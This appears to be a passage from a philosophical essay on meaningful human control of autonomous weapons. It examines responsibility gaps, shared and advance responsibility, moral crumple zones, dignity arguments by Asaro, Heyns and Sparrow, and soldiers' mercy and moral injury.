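To see what the conditions imply, suppose a commander releases a loitering munition to search ten kilometres of road for an hour and attack anything with the heat and outline of an armoured vehicle. A tractor comes along, pulling a trailer in which a family is sheltering under a sheet-metal cover. The munition hits the trailer and kills them.

The commander wanted to destroy armoured vehicles and spare civilians. The munition would have attacked a tank, but it also attacked this family, because it could detect nothing that distinguished them from a tank's crew. It therefore did not track the commander's reasons on this road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, and they accept that someone may need to set a threshold for reliability. But a weapon that regularly confuses covered trailers with armoured vehicles would presumably fall below that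 threshold wherever families travel in trailers. If a tank had come along first and the munition had hit it, the munition would still have failed to track the commander's reasons, though probably nobody would have noticed.

Whether tracing succeeds depends on who knew what:

| What people knew before the strike | Does the strike trace back to anyone? |
| --- | --- |
| The developers had reported that the software confuses trailers with armoured vehicles. The commander read this, knew that families were using the road, and went ahead. | Yes, to the commander. |
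| The developers knew about the fault but thought that using the weapon safely was the commander's job. The commander expected to answer for the strike but had too little training and overestimated the software. | No, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. |
| Careful tests had not revealed the fault, and nobody had reason to suspect it. | No. |

The middle case is modelled on their own example of a responsibility gap. The developers understood the weapon but did not feel responsible, and the commander felt responsible but did not understand the weapon, so no single person had both kinds of understanding. Finding a gap here is odd if the question is whom to blame. Not feeling responsible is a poor excuse, and the developers could surely have understood that people would blame them for keeping quiet about a fault. Whoever sent the commander out without enough training may also be to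 blame.

The verdict makes more sense if the aim is to prevent deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing is also meant to ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to stop unwanted outcomes. In the middle case, nobody had both the knowledge and the motive to keep the munition away from that road, even if a court could later find several people at fault.

### Whose reasons should a weapon follow?

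The tracking condition is harder to apply when a commander is callous. If the commander in the top row of the table did not care whether families died, the munition served the commander's purposes well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over it, and is plainly guilty. On their account, control makes the commander responsible for the attack even when the attack is wrong.

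This result depends on counting the commander's reasons as the relevant ones. The definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so they could belong to a designer, a programmer, a legislator or a policy-maker. If the legislators' reasons counted, the munition would have to spare civilians even if the commander wanted them dead, and it could be under human control even when it did not carry out that commander's order. The account's treatment of self-driving cars is closer to this second reading, because under it the cars should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, not each driver's private interpretation of them.

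Engineers need to know which reasons a system should respond to before they can build it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, suggest that designers specify a "moral operational design domain", which covers where a system ought to operate as well as where it technically can. For example, a munition might be able to search a road full of refugees, but its moral domain would exclude the road. This turns the relevant reasons into something designers can work with, though someone still has to decide whose reasons they are.

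If the purpose of control is to keep someone responsible, there is a good argument that the weapon should track the reasons of whoever will answer for the attack. Suppose the munition followed priorities that a ministry had set, perhaps that destroying armour was worth a high risk to passing traffic, and the commander could not change them. Tracing might lead to the commander, who would then take the blame for the ministry's choice. Tracking and tracing should lead to the same people, either by giving the commander the choice or by holding the ministry responsible for it.

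The law can also limit what a weapon does. When software blocks an unlawful strike, no one has to answer for a killing they did not choose, so letting the law override the commander's reasons in this way creates no new gap in responsibility. But a treaty that required only control, and not obedience to the law, would permit a weapon that carried out a massacre as its commander ordered.

### Responsibility that several people share

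Few people in a modern army understand both the software and the battlefield, but Miller's account of responsibility does not require anyone to. He describes a drone crew responding to a soldier's report of a man burying a bomb. Analysts study the video and correctly judge that the report is true, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person does their part believing that together they will achieve a goal they share. Miller concludes that they killed the man together and that each of them, including the analysts, is morally responsible for the killing, jointly with the others.

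Armies can also create responsibilities. If an army assigns a named officer to test software against the vehicles people drive in the area, that officer is responsible for any failure to test it. Miller thinks redesigning roles this way could close responsibility gaps. He also sees grounds for making a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome its members jointly caused, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible.

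Joint responsibility handles the middle case of the trailer strike better than tracing does. The developers and the commander each had half the understanding they needed, and each could have asked the other for the missing half. Miller includes designers and manufacturers among those who may share responsibility. But his argument is weaker for people far from the attack. A programmer who wrote a vehicle detector for car parks, which a weapons company later reused, shares no goal with the commander and may never have heard of the war.

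Sharing responsibility also has a practical drawback, because when a hundred people are jointly responsible, each may feel hardly responsible at all. Assigning specific checks to named people before a strike should help more than punishing a unit after it, because those people know in time what they have to do.

New roles do little for the case in which careful tests found nothing. A duty to look for faults would not help an officer find one that no reasonable test would reveal. Blaming the officer would be unfair, though the state could still compensate the family and tell them what happened. Miller himself does not think shared responsibility makes every weapon acceptable. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation, and permit some that attack by themselves while a person can still stop them.

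### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some weapons act too quickly for anyone to follow, some do almost nothing for weeks, and some operate in swarms too large to watch. Devitt proposes that a commander could think through the use of such weapons beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would work through an operation in simulations that slow down a fast weapon, or speed up a slow one, until a person can follow what it does. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" setting out what the weapon may do while nobody can intervene.

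The signature counts only if the commander is free from coercion, competent, and properly informed about both the weapon and the operation. In the middle case of the trailer strike, an advance control directive would have been invalid because the commander did not know about the fault. If the developers had explained the fault during the simulations, the commander could have excluded roads that families were using.

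Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. War is no more predictable than illness, but she hopes that a machine, unlike a patient, can have a small and fixed set of functions.

The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander accepts risks to other people who have not agreed to them. The commander's signature can establish who is responsible for an attack, but it cannot replace the consent of the people the weapon endangers.

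Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that command should replace control as the guiding idea. In their view, "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and an operator who micromanages it, and this assumption keeps armies from getting the full benefit of autonomous systems. Their alternative builds on mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which commanders set the purpose and the acceptable risk and let subordinates decide how to proceed. They cite Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders.

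Their complaint about micromanagement does not apply to every account of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, allow a person to control a weapon from far away and well in advance. A more serious problem is that mission command relies on subordinates who are themselves responsible for how they use their freedom. The army can court-martial a lieutenant who abuses that freedom by shooting prisoners. Giving a drone the same freedom transfers the task but no responsibility. The commander remains answerable for everything the drone does, and so has reason to set tighter limits for a drone than for an equally skilled lieutenant. Hepworth and colleagues do recognise that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

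### When the nearest person takes the blame

Any rule that makes a named person responsible for a strike can produce a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system's actions. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains in its description of her work that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

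The reviewers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets were at risk of becoming such a zone. If one of them had approved the strike on the trailer, the file would record that officer's approval, but might not record who demanded the pace, who accepted the error rate or who chose the software. Convicting only the officer would leave in place the conditions that made the mistake likely. Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", meaning someone sane and well-meaning whose role in the decision is so diminished that they no longer have the freedom, awareness or ability to act that responsibility requires.

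An override button may not be enough to make the operator responsible. Miller considers a weapon that defends against a single attacker when civilians are close by. The operator can physically stop it but has no time to judge whether to do so. If using the weapon is justified at all, Miller holds the commanders who decided to deploy it responsible for the results.

Misplaced blame can also make a weapon more dangerous. Devitt warns that people who cannot keep up with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, for fear of being blamed. Operators have a reason to do nothing if they expect to be punished for a wrong intervention but not for leaving the software alone.

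Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. For someone who approves strikes, this would have to include at least:

- information about the target and about the weapon's known faults;
- enough time to use that information;
- a means of refusing or stopping the attack that works in practice;
- permission to refuse without punishment, even when refusals slow down the campaign.

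If a reviewer lacks the time, the information or the freedom to refuse, responsibility should pass to whoever failed to provide it. Developers who concealed that the system confused trailers with armoured vehicles should answer for the family's deaths. So should a headquarters that demanded an approval every 20 seconds. Investigators can establish this only if armies keep records of who set the pace, accepted the error rate and approved the tests, as well as who pressed the button. The same records would also show when a reviewer had all three but did not look, and so deserves the blame.

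## The dignity of the people attacked

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills only enemy soldiers and stays within the law, and a named officer will answer for every strike. Concern for lives and concern about responsibility then give little reason to object to it. Many people still object because they think there is something wrong with a killing that no person decided on, and that it wrongs the soldier who dies.

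*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) helps separate this objection from others by tracing the horror of autonomous weapons to three sources: machines with their own ideas about whom to harm, humans with no role in the decision, and machines with too little information to be accurate. Engineers might fix the third, but no improvement in accuracy would give humans a role in the decision.

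### What the claim is

The claim is that a person killed by a weapon is wronged if nobody decided on that killing, even if the attack was accurate and lawful and a soldier in the same position could permissibly have fired.

A court that convicts a guilty man without hearing him wrongs him even though the verdict is right. Hearings help courts avoid mistakes, but he could complain even if nobody doubted his guilt, because the court owed him a hearing. Under the dignity argument, an attacker similarly owes the people it kills a human decision, so human control would be valuable apart from its results.

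The phrase "decided on that killing" is ambiguous, however. It could mean that somebody chose this particular man, chose the attack in which he died, or only approved a description that he later matched. Much of the disagreement about dignity is over which of these is enough.

### A decision that nobody may delegate

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave the argument one of its early and most demanding forms. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He argues that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well is an empirical question, he says, and whether it ought to make them at all is a moral one.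 His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An attacker has to interpret the rules of distinction and proportionality. For example, a civilian who takes part in hostilities loses protection, but only if the act is likely to do enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.
2. The law asks for more than correct answers. It imposes a duty to consider the lives that an attack may cost.
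3. Only a responsible human can carry out this duty. A commander may pass it to a subordinate, who is also responsible, but not to a machine.
4. So a human must make an informed decision before each use of lethal force.

The duty to consider the lives of the people attacked matters most, because without it a sufficiently accurate machine would be enough. Asaro supports this duty by comparing war with justice. He describes due process as essentially the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding. A legal system that replaced its judges with software would deny people this right, however good its verdicts were.

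The comparison is weaker in war than in court, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing from anyone. The law of war generally allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants because of the side they belong to, even while they sleep, without asking what each one has done. A human can still ask whether the target is a combatant, whether he has surrendered, whether his death would achieve anything and whether to spare him. Those questions matter, but answering them does not amount to anything close to due process.

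Asaro's comparison works better for a civilian suspected of helping fighters, and better still for policing, where officers must judge suspects by what they are doing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes the lawyer Christof Heyns, who called using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Someone could accept that and still doubt that it holds on a battlefield.

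Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, complain that this kind of objection ends in a moral principle that people simply accept or reject. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which addresses human beings throughout and appeals to their judgement and compassion. The law is written that way, but the states that wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949 had little reason to imagine soldiers who weren't human. Their wording reflects that assumption, and is weaker evidence that they would have rejected autonomous weapons.

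### Someone who bears the cost of each death

Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when he wrote *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He asks readers to assume that autonomous weapons obey the law and save lives on average. Even then, he says, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill and when, whether the people killed are civilians or enemy fighters. If it is wrong, no other consideration can justify using them.

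Heyns's main reason is that a human being has to decide to kill and "internalize" the loss of each life. He writes that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Mortality presumably matters because something with no life to lose cannot appreciate what it is taking. Heyns also notes that legal systems around the world avoid trying people in their absence, and that societies let machines act as line umpires but not as judges.

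His later article, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), separates "can they do it?" from "should they do it?". The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is already physically absent from the killing. Heyns argues that with an autonomous weapon people can be psychologically absent too, because nobody decides on the spot to open fire. He calls the result "death by algorithm". Campaigners often make the similar complaint that the weapon reduces a person to a data point.

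These are two separate complaints, that nobody on the attacking side bears the weight of the death and that the attacker knows the victim only as a set of measurements. Either can apply without the other. An officer might agonise over whether to approve a target profile, and so bear the weight of the deaths, even though the weapon will detect only heat and outline. An analyst might read a long file on a man, including his name and the names of his children, and approve his killing without hesitation.

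It is hard to say what bearing the moral burden of an attack involves. It must be more than a feeling, since a gunner who sleeps well has not wronged the dead more than one who has nightmares. More plausibly, somebody must recognise that people will die, judge that the attack is worth it, and be ready to answer for that judgement. But this is close to the demand for responsibility. Heyns himself describes a growing view that autonomous weapons are acceptable where humans are the real decision-makers, to the extent that someone is accountable if things go wrong. If dignity required only this accountability, an army could satisfy it by closing its responsibility gaps, and the dignity argument would add nothing new. It adds something only if it also requires somebody to judge that these deaths are worth it.

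### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow, who made the responsibility-gap argument in 2007, later looked for a deeper objection. His *Robots and Respect* (2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to other people must be aimed at them as subjects. It should show an attitude to the person, "rather than just to the situation", and the person should be able to recognise this. Nagel thinks this relationship can exist even between enemies trying to kill each other. On Sparrow's reading, soldiers acknowledge a person's humanity just by asking whether that person might have a right not to be attacked.

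If an autonomous weapon decides whom to attack, this relationship seems to be missing, and Sparrow thinks this explains much of the public's unease about killer robots. But he also says that the weapon may be only a tool with which an officer kills, in which case the relationship is between the officer and the people the officer intends to kill. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. Nobody can know whom a mine will kill when soldiers lay it, because that depends on who comes along. If respect is possible with these weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it should be impossible with an autonomous one.

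He allows that a weapon might have enough agency, or something sufficiently like it, to break the connection between the officer's intention and the death. But some of the weapons in development when he wrote seemed likely to have no agency at all, and the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia surely has none either.

Sparrow therefore argues instead that even if the officer and the victim have a relationship, it may be disrespectful, and that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but they agree much more widely that the dead deserve respect. Sparrow argues that most people similarly feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for the value of that person's life. He thinks a treaty could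 therefore treat autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, but he admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

The comparison with corpses shows that a convention can make an act disrespectful even when the person doing it means no insult. But conventions change, and if both sides in several wars sent drones to kill each other's infantry, using a drone might come to express no more contempt than firing a shell. The argument would then no longer hold, even though the killing itself had not changed. The argument therefore supports negotiating a treaty while people still feel revulsion better than it explains why they should feel it.

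### One soldier, four deaths

A hypothetical case helps to compare these arguments. An enemy infantryman is neither wounded nor surrendering, and his opponents may lawfully kill him. He dies in one of four ways.

- **Barrage.** Scouts report that his company is in a wood. An artillery officer considers how many people are likely to die, decides that the attack is justified, and orders 200 shells into the wood. One of them kills him.
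- **Mine.** Engineers laid it on a track three months ago, and he steps on it.
- **Script.** A sentry has orders to shoot any armed man who crosses a canal at night. The sentry sees him cross and fires without thinking about it.
- **Drone.** That morning a commander approved a target profile, a human figure carrying a rifle anywhere in a square four kilometres across. In the afternoon a drone finds a match and attacks.

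Here is what each version seems to imply about whether the killing wrongs him:

| What dignity requires | Barrage | Mine | Script | Drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A considered human decision for each use of force | No wrong, if the barrage is one use of force | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Someone who bears the cost of the death | No wrong | Wrong | Unclear | Depends on what the commander considered |
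| Not treating him as a data point | No wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A relationship between persons, with the weapon as a tool | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
| Not treating him in a way that people widely regard as disrespectful | Probably no wrong | Disputed | Probably no wrong | Wrong, while most people see it that way |

Asaro and Heyns directly support some of these verdicts. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns lists the machine's lack of morality and mortality among the reasons for banning landmines. The other verdicts come from applying their arguments to cases they did not discuss in this form.

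Asaro's requirement gives plausible answers about the mine and the drone, but it depends heavily on how much a single "use of force" includes. If one considered decision can cover the whole barrage, the infantryman in the wood is not wronged. If every death needs its own decision, the barrage wrongs everyone it kills, as does nearly all artillery fire. That may be true, but the argument would then condemn most of modern warfare rather than autonomous weapons in particular.

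The sentry is a harder case for Asaro. He says that a person who must approve targets without enough time or information may be "no better than an automaton", so for him a human's presence alone cannot be enough. The sentry had the time but did not use it. Yet soldiers often act on orders like these, and it seems odd to say that the sentry wronged an armed enemy whom he could have shot just as lawfully after a minute's reflection.

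A defender of Asaro could reply that the sentry, unlike the drone, might have noticed something the orders left out. If the man had been carrying a child as well as a rifle, the sentry might have held fire. This difference is real, but it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, and engineers could narrow it by making the drone abort whenever it detects a child. It also doesn't obviously make being killed by the drone worse for the man, who was carrying only a rifle.

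The complaint about data points has the strangest implications, because it counts against the sentry, who knew only that the man was armed and had crossed the canal, but not against the barrage, which was fired with no information about the man at all. If killing someone on the basis of a few measurements is an insult, killing him on the basis of none can hardly be more respectful. A drone that checks whether a man has raised his hands uses more information about him as an individual than any shell does.

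Sparrow's argument about relationships has the opposite fault. Once the weapon counts as a tool, the argument permits everything in the table, including a mine that kills someone long after its makers have forgotten about it. It requires only that somebody once intended to kill whoever came along. His argument from convention matches popular judgements much better, but only because it consists of those judgements.

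### Are other weapons any better?

The most common objection to the dignity argument is that other weapons, such as the barrage and the mine, treat people no better. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, argues that his distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory, and so cannot support a moral difference between them.

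Some people who make this objection argue that, for the victim, death by the same missile is the same whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow has a good answer. If the autonomous aircraft is the officer's tool, it is part of the means by which the officer kills, and the means can be disrespectful even if the explosion is identical. His corpse example supports this, since people can wrong someone without adding to that person's suffering.

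The objection is harder to answer when it compares what the attackers knew and decided. Suppose the artillery officer has the same scouts' report and gives the same thought to who would die, but sends a drone to search the wood for ten minutes instead of shelling it. The drone kills the infantryman. He seems to have no complaint against this officer that he would not have against the one who fired the shells. If anything, the drone is less likely to kill a farmer hiding in the wood.

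One response is to accept that the familiar weapons are also disrespectful. Sparrow observes that people already feel uneasy about anonymous killing from a distance, especially about mines, and that the comparison might make them more uncomfortable with the old weapons instead of less worried about the new ones. This response is consistent, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines. But hardly anyone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons proposes banning artillery.

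A better response is to distinguish the ten-minute search from the drone that kills in the afternoon. By then the company the commander had in mind may have moved on. The drone might find a deserter walking home, or a man from another unit whom the commander would have had no reason to kill. Nobody has considered the situation in which this man dies. The mine is worse, because three months have passed and the front may have moved.

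This suggests that attackers owe it to the people they may kill to have somebody consider them, at least as a group, in roughly the situation in which they will die. On this view, the barrage and the short search can be respectful enough, but the mine is not. The afternoon drone is in between, depending on how much has changed since the morning. The sentry's killing is acceptable if whoever gave the order had recently thought about who would be crossing the canal.

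This principle seems to fit the four cases better than any of the original versions. It also connects dignity with the limits on time and area that Article 36 wanted for other reasons. But accepting it means giving up the claim that an autonomous weapon always wrongs the people it kills. Under this principle, the weapon wrongs them only to the extent that it operates beyond what anyone has thought about.

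### When respect costs lives

*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, discusses the claim that machines would dehumanise war. It suggests that if they reduced some of war's cruelty and pain, it would be reasonable to ask whether dehumanising it is really a bad thing. In reply to Sparrow, it argues that if an army may permissibly send soldiers, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons instead, sending the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

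Sparrow rejects comparisons of this kind. An army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others typically kill three. He suggests that the standard for avoiding deliberate and negligent attacks on civilians is perfection, and that it is fair to hold humans to it because they are free to comply. A commander who sends a machine that will foreseeably break the rules therefore does something wrong even if soldiers would have broken them more often.

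This argument is persuasive about intentional killing but less so about mistakes. Soldiers who take reasonable care will still sometimes kill the wrong person, and few people think this makes it wrong to send them. If careful engineers and commanders can expect a machine to make fewer such mistakes, it isn't obvious why we should demand perfection from them but not from careful soldiers. Heyns, who opposes full autonomy on other grounds, accepts that a machine's accuracy should be compared with that of humans in the same situation.

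One could also ask civilians which weapons they would prefer. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Those drones had human pilots, but the same argument would apply to autonomous ones. Sparrow calls the argument a red herring because the civilians probably did nothing to cause the conflict, and the choice put to them amounts to "let us risk your lives with machines, or we will threaten you with our soldiers". He regards any consent they give as coerced.

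He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack. But it may still matter in choosing between two attacks if one will happen anyway. Hostages who ask the police to negotiate instead of storming the building have not freely chosen their situation either, but ignoring what they want would seem disrespectful.

The conflict is sharpest when respecting combatants would lead to civilian deaths. Suppose that soldiers and autonomous drones would kill the same ten enemy fighters, but the soldiers would also kill a child by mistake. Heyns's position in 2013, that the wrongness of machine killing would override everything else, seems to imply that the army must send the soldiers. The fighters would then have the benefit of a human decision to kill them, but the child would die as a result. This is very hard to accept. Protecting the dignity of combatants may justify some sacrifice, but it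 does not seem plausible that no number of lives could outweigh it.

Asaro has a way to avoid the choice in many cases. If a machine can distinguish civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he says, the army should use it to advise the soldier. The machine's accuracy would then help protect the child, and a human would still decide whether to attack the fighters. This works if the soldier has time to take the advice and is no more likely to make a mistake after hearing it. When seconds matter, the target is often an incoming missile, and destroying it threatens nobody's dignity. The conflict remains in the smaller set of cases where an army must attack people too quickly for anyone to think about it.

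### Should dignity come first?

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that opponents of autonomous weapons should emphasise dignity over the protection of civilians. They write that an argument based on machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants is vulnerable to "technological fixes", because engineers may one day give machines that ability. The argument also implies that using the weapons against combatants is acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed, which they find morally troubling. They prefer the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

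Their first reason is sound but limited. No improvement in image recognition could refute the claim that an attacker owes its victims a human decision. But evidence can't support the claim either, so it will do little to persuade people who don't already share the intuition. Test results might change the mind of a general who doubts that machines can recognise farmers, but it's less clear what would persuade one who thinks a quick death from a drone is no more insulting than a quick death from a mortar.

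The second reason is partly circular. Attacking combatants with autonomous weapons is troubling if it wrongs them, but people disagree about whether it does. But Rosert and Sauer are right that the civilian argument does not cover combatants. Someone who feels that machines should not hunt soldiers has to give a reason that applies to soldiers, and dignity is the most obvious candidate.

Their principle needs the same clarification as Asaro's. An officer who sends a drone into the wood for ten minutes has made a life-and-death decision, and so, in a sense, has the commander who approves a profile for the day. The principle therefore excludes these weapons only if it specifies what the human must decide about.

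### Whose dignity?

"Dignity" can mean a worth that every person has and cannot lose, freedom from humiliation, or composure in the face of hardship or death. A man whom a drone kills in his sleep suffers no humiliation and has no chance to show composure. An argument about his dignity must therefore concern his worth as a person, and whether the attacker acted in a way that recognised it.

The argument also changes with the person whose dignity is supposed to be at stake.

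The appeal to dignity is most distinctive when it concerns the targeted combatant, because it can explain why even an accurate and lawful strike would be wrong. It fits with other things soldiers owe their enemies, such as accepting a surrender and treating a corpse decently. But if the dignity is the combatant's own, he could perhaps waive the protection. Two armies might agree to fight only with machines, and their soldiers might prefer this. It would then be hard to say either side was still wronging the other's soldiers.

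Civilians who die as a side effect are in a different position, since nobody targets them even in an ordinary attack. Their claim is that somebody should have weighed their lives before accepting the risk. Asaro holds that the values in this comparison are not fixed in advance, and that people partly set them by making the judgement. A program that applies last month's limit on civilian deaths to today's attack would deny these people's lives that consideration, as would a human officer who applied the same limit without thinking. Heyns warns that civilians who survive may have to live with the fear of being killed by robots, but surveys and doctors could measure this harm, and piloted drones cause fear too.

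If an army uses a person as a component that presses a button, the operator's dignity is at stake. This mainly wrongs the operator, and would do so even if every target were a building.

Heyns also appeals to humanity as a whole. He reports widespread concern that allowing machines to kill people may "denigrate the value of life itself". He says soldiers are capable of depravity but also of grace and compassion, while an army of machines built to meet the minimum standard could never exceed it. He suggests that the leaders who founded the United Nations did so partly because they had personally taken the central decisions of two world wars. No individual could waive a protection that exists for everyone's sake. But these claims are about how autonomous weapons would affect societies over time, so they depend on evidence in a way that the claim about the individual victim does not. The history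 he cites is weak evidence, because nuclear weapons and other factors may also explain why there has been no third world war.

### How much human involvement would be enough?

Asaro argues that the human who decides must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. By this standard, the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets did not give those people the consideration they were owed, even when the target was a combatant and the strike was lawful. A lower error rate would not fix this, because each person would still have been given too little thought.

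Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for meaningful human control over all military AI systems to extend to their speed and scale, so that both stay within people's cognitive capacities. The purpose is broader than dignity, but dignity is an additional reason for it, because nobody can think seriously about a thousand separate attacks in a day, as an officer can about an attack on one company in a wood.

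However, human involvement cannot guarantee respect. A soldier who hates the enemy may choose each victim personally and enjoy killing them. This satisfies a rule that a human must decide and, in a way, Nagel's demand for an attitude to the person. Most people would still think the soldier had failed to respect those he killed. A human decision may be necessary for respect, but it also matters what the person considers when making it.

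For the drone with its morning profile, the commander would have to know who was likely to be in the square and what they were doing there, and judge that killing them was justified. The approval would expire when that knowledge went out of date, perhaps after an hour at a busy crossroads and much later in an evacuated trench system. Someone who believes everyone deserves an individual decision will find this inadequate, and may prefer to forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people at all. But they should then explain why the infantryman in the wood did not deserve an individual decision before the artillery fired on him.

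## Soldiers' conscience, restraint on war and military need

A person who has to decide whether the infantryman in the wood dies may let him live. This matters both to the infantryman and to the soldier who has to live with the decision. Human control could also protect people far from the fighting if it made wars harder to start or easier to stop. Commanders have their own reasons for wanting human control, but also some strong reasons for doing without it.

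### The man in the bath

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), collected five accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette and wanted one too. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, spared a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he was "visibly a fellow-creature". In the other two accounts, one German looked too funny to shoot and another was wandering about in the spring sunshine.

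Walzer treats these refusals as acts of kindness. The rules of war allowed the soldiers to shoot, and their enemies had no right to be spared. Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German, and on Walzer's account that was permissible. Mercy therefore differs from dignity as a reason for human control, because it is good if someone can spare the man even though nobody owes it to him.

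Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that a machine could take over this role. Drawing on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, she argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that pity and forgiveness come from people's experience of living with one another, and that no part of a weapon has this experience.

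A programmer could still tell a drone to ignore men in baths, but mercy is hard to turn into a rule. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) about US marines in Afghanistan who caught some insurgents in an alley. The marines were about to fire when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. They lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey said that an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and that if engineers trained it to spare people with coffins, all insurgents would carry coffins. The same would happen if soldiers always spared people with coffins, so they can show this kind of mercy only because the enemy cannot count on it.

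Nobody knows how many lives mercy saves. Orwell claimed that such mercy happens all the time in wars, but Walzer says he does not know what evidence Orwell had. Mercy can also get soldiers killed. After a British officer had the German in the sunshine scared off, a sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) discusses Yvonne Chiu's view that soldiers who spare easy targets mistake war for a fair contest and may prolong the war.

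If mercy is worth protecting, having someone approve each target isn't enough. Lussu had time to watch the Austrians drink their coffee and to think about what he was doing. An operator who sees a heat outline for 20 seconds could not notice a cigarette, but drone cameras often show much more. The Past's *War Classics*, a 2026 article on Walzer's book, asks how drone operators in Ukraine feel when they watch a soldier's final moment of terror. Many of them see the man clearly and kill him anyway, so human control may not make mercy common, even though it makes it possible.

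### Anger, distance and moral injury

Arkin claims that machines could obey the law better than frightened or angry soldiers. This is a serious reply to anyone who values human discretion, because a soldier who can choose to spare an enemy can also choose to kill a prisoner. His argument is weaker if software can block unlawful attacks and a person can still refuse lawful ones.

Olsthoorn suggests that distance from the battlefield might also leave drone pilots less affected than other soldiers by frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge. But distance can make killing too easy. After treating Vietnam veterans, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote of "numbed" warfare, in which the people being bombed do not exist psychologically for those who bomb them.

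Olsthoorn contrasts this with Peter Lee's research on British Reaper drone crews. Lee found that the crew of a low-flying Tornado jet may be more emotionally disengaged from an enemy below than a Reaper crew thousands of miles away. What a crew sees of the target, and for how long, may matter more than how far away the crew is.

Seeing more can harm soldiers. Olsthoorn says that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. An autonomous weapon might spare them, because nobody would have to watch a particular man die. If the only aim were to protect soldiers' mental health, this would be a good reason for less human control.

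Schwarz believes that killing should always remain troubling. It would be perverse to want soldiers to suffer, but an army that spared them distress by hiding the killing would also take away their chance to object. Operators who approve killings they cannot assess may later feel guilty about decisions they had little part in. An army could reduce such moral injury by giving operators enough time and information to refuse attacks they think are wrong.

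Only some accounts of military honour support human control. Many people think honour requires soldiers to risk their own lives. On that view, a remotely piloted strike is dishonourable too, so putting a person in control does not help. Olsthoorn thinks restraint in using violence is what defines soldiers. Human control serves that kind of honour well, provided the person has a real opportunity to hold back.

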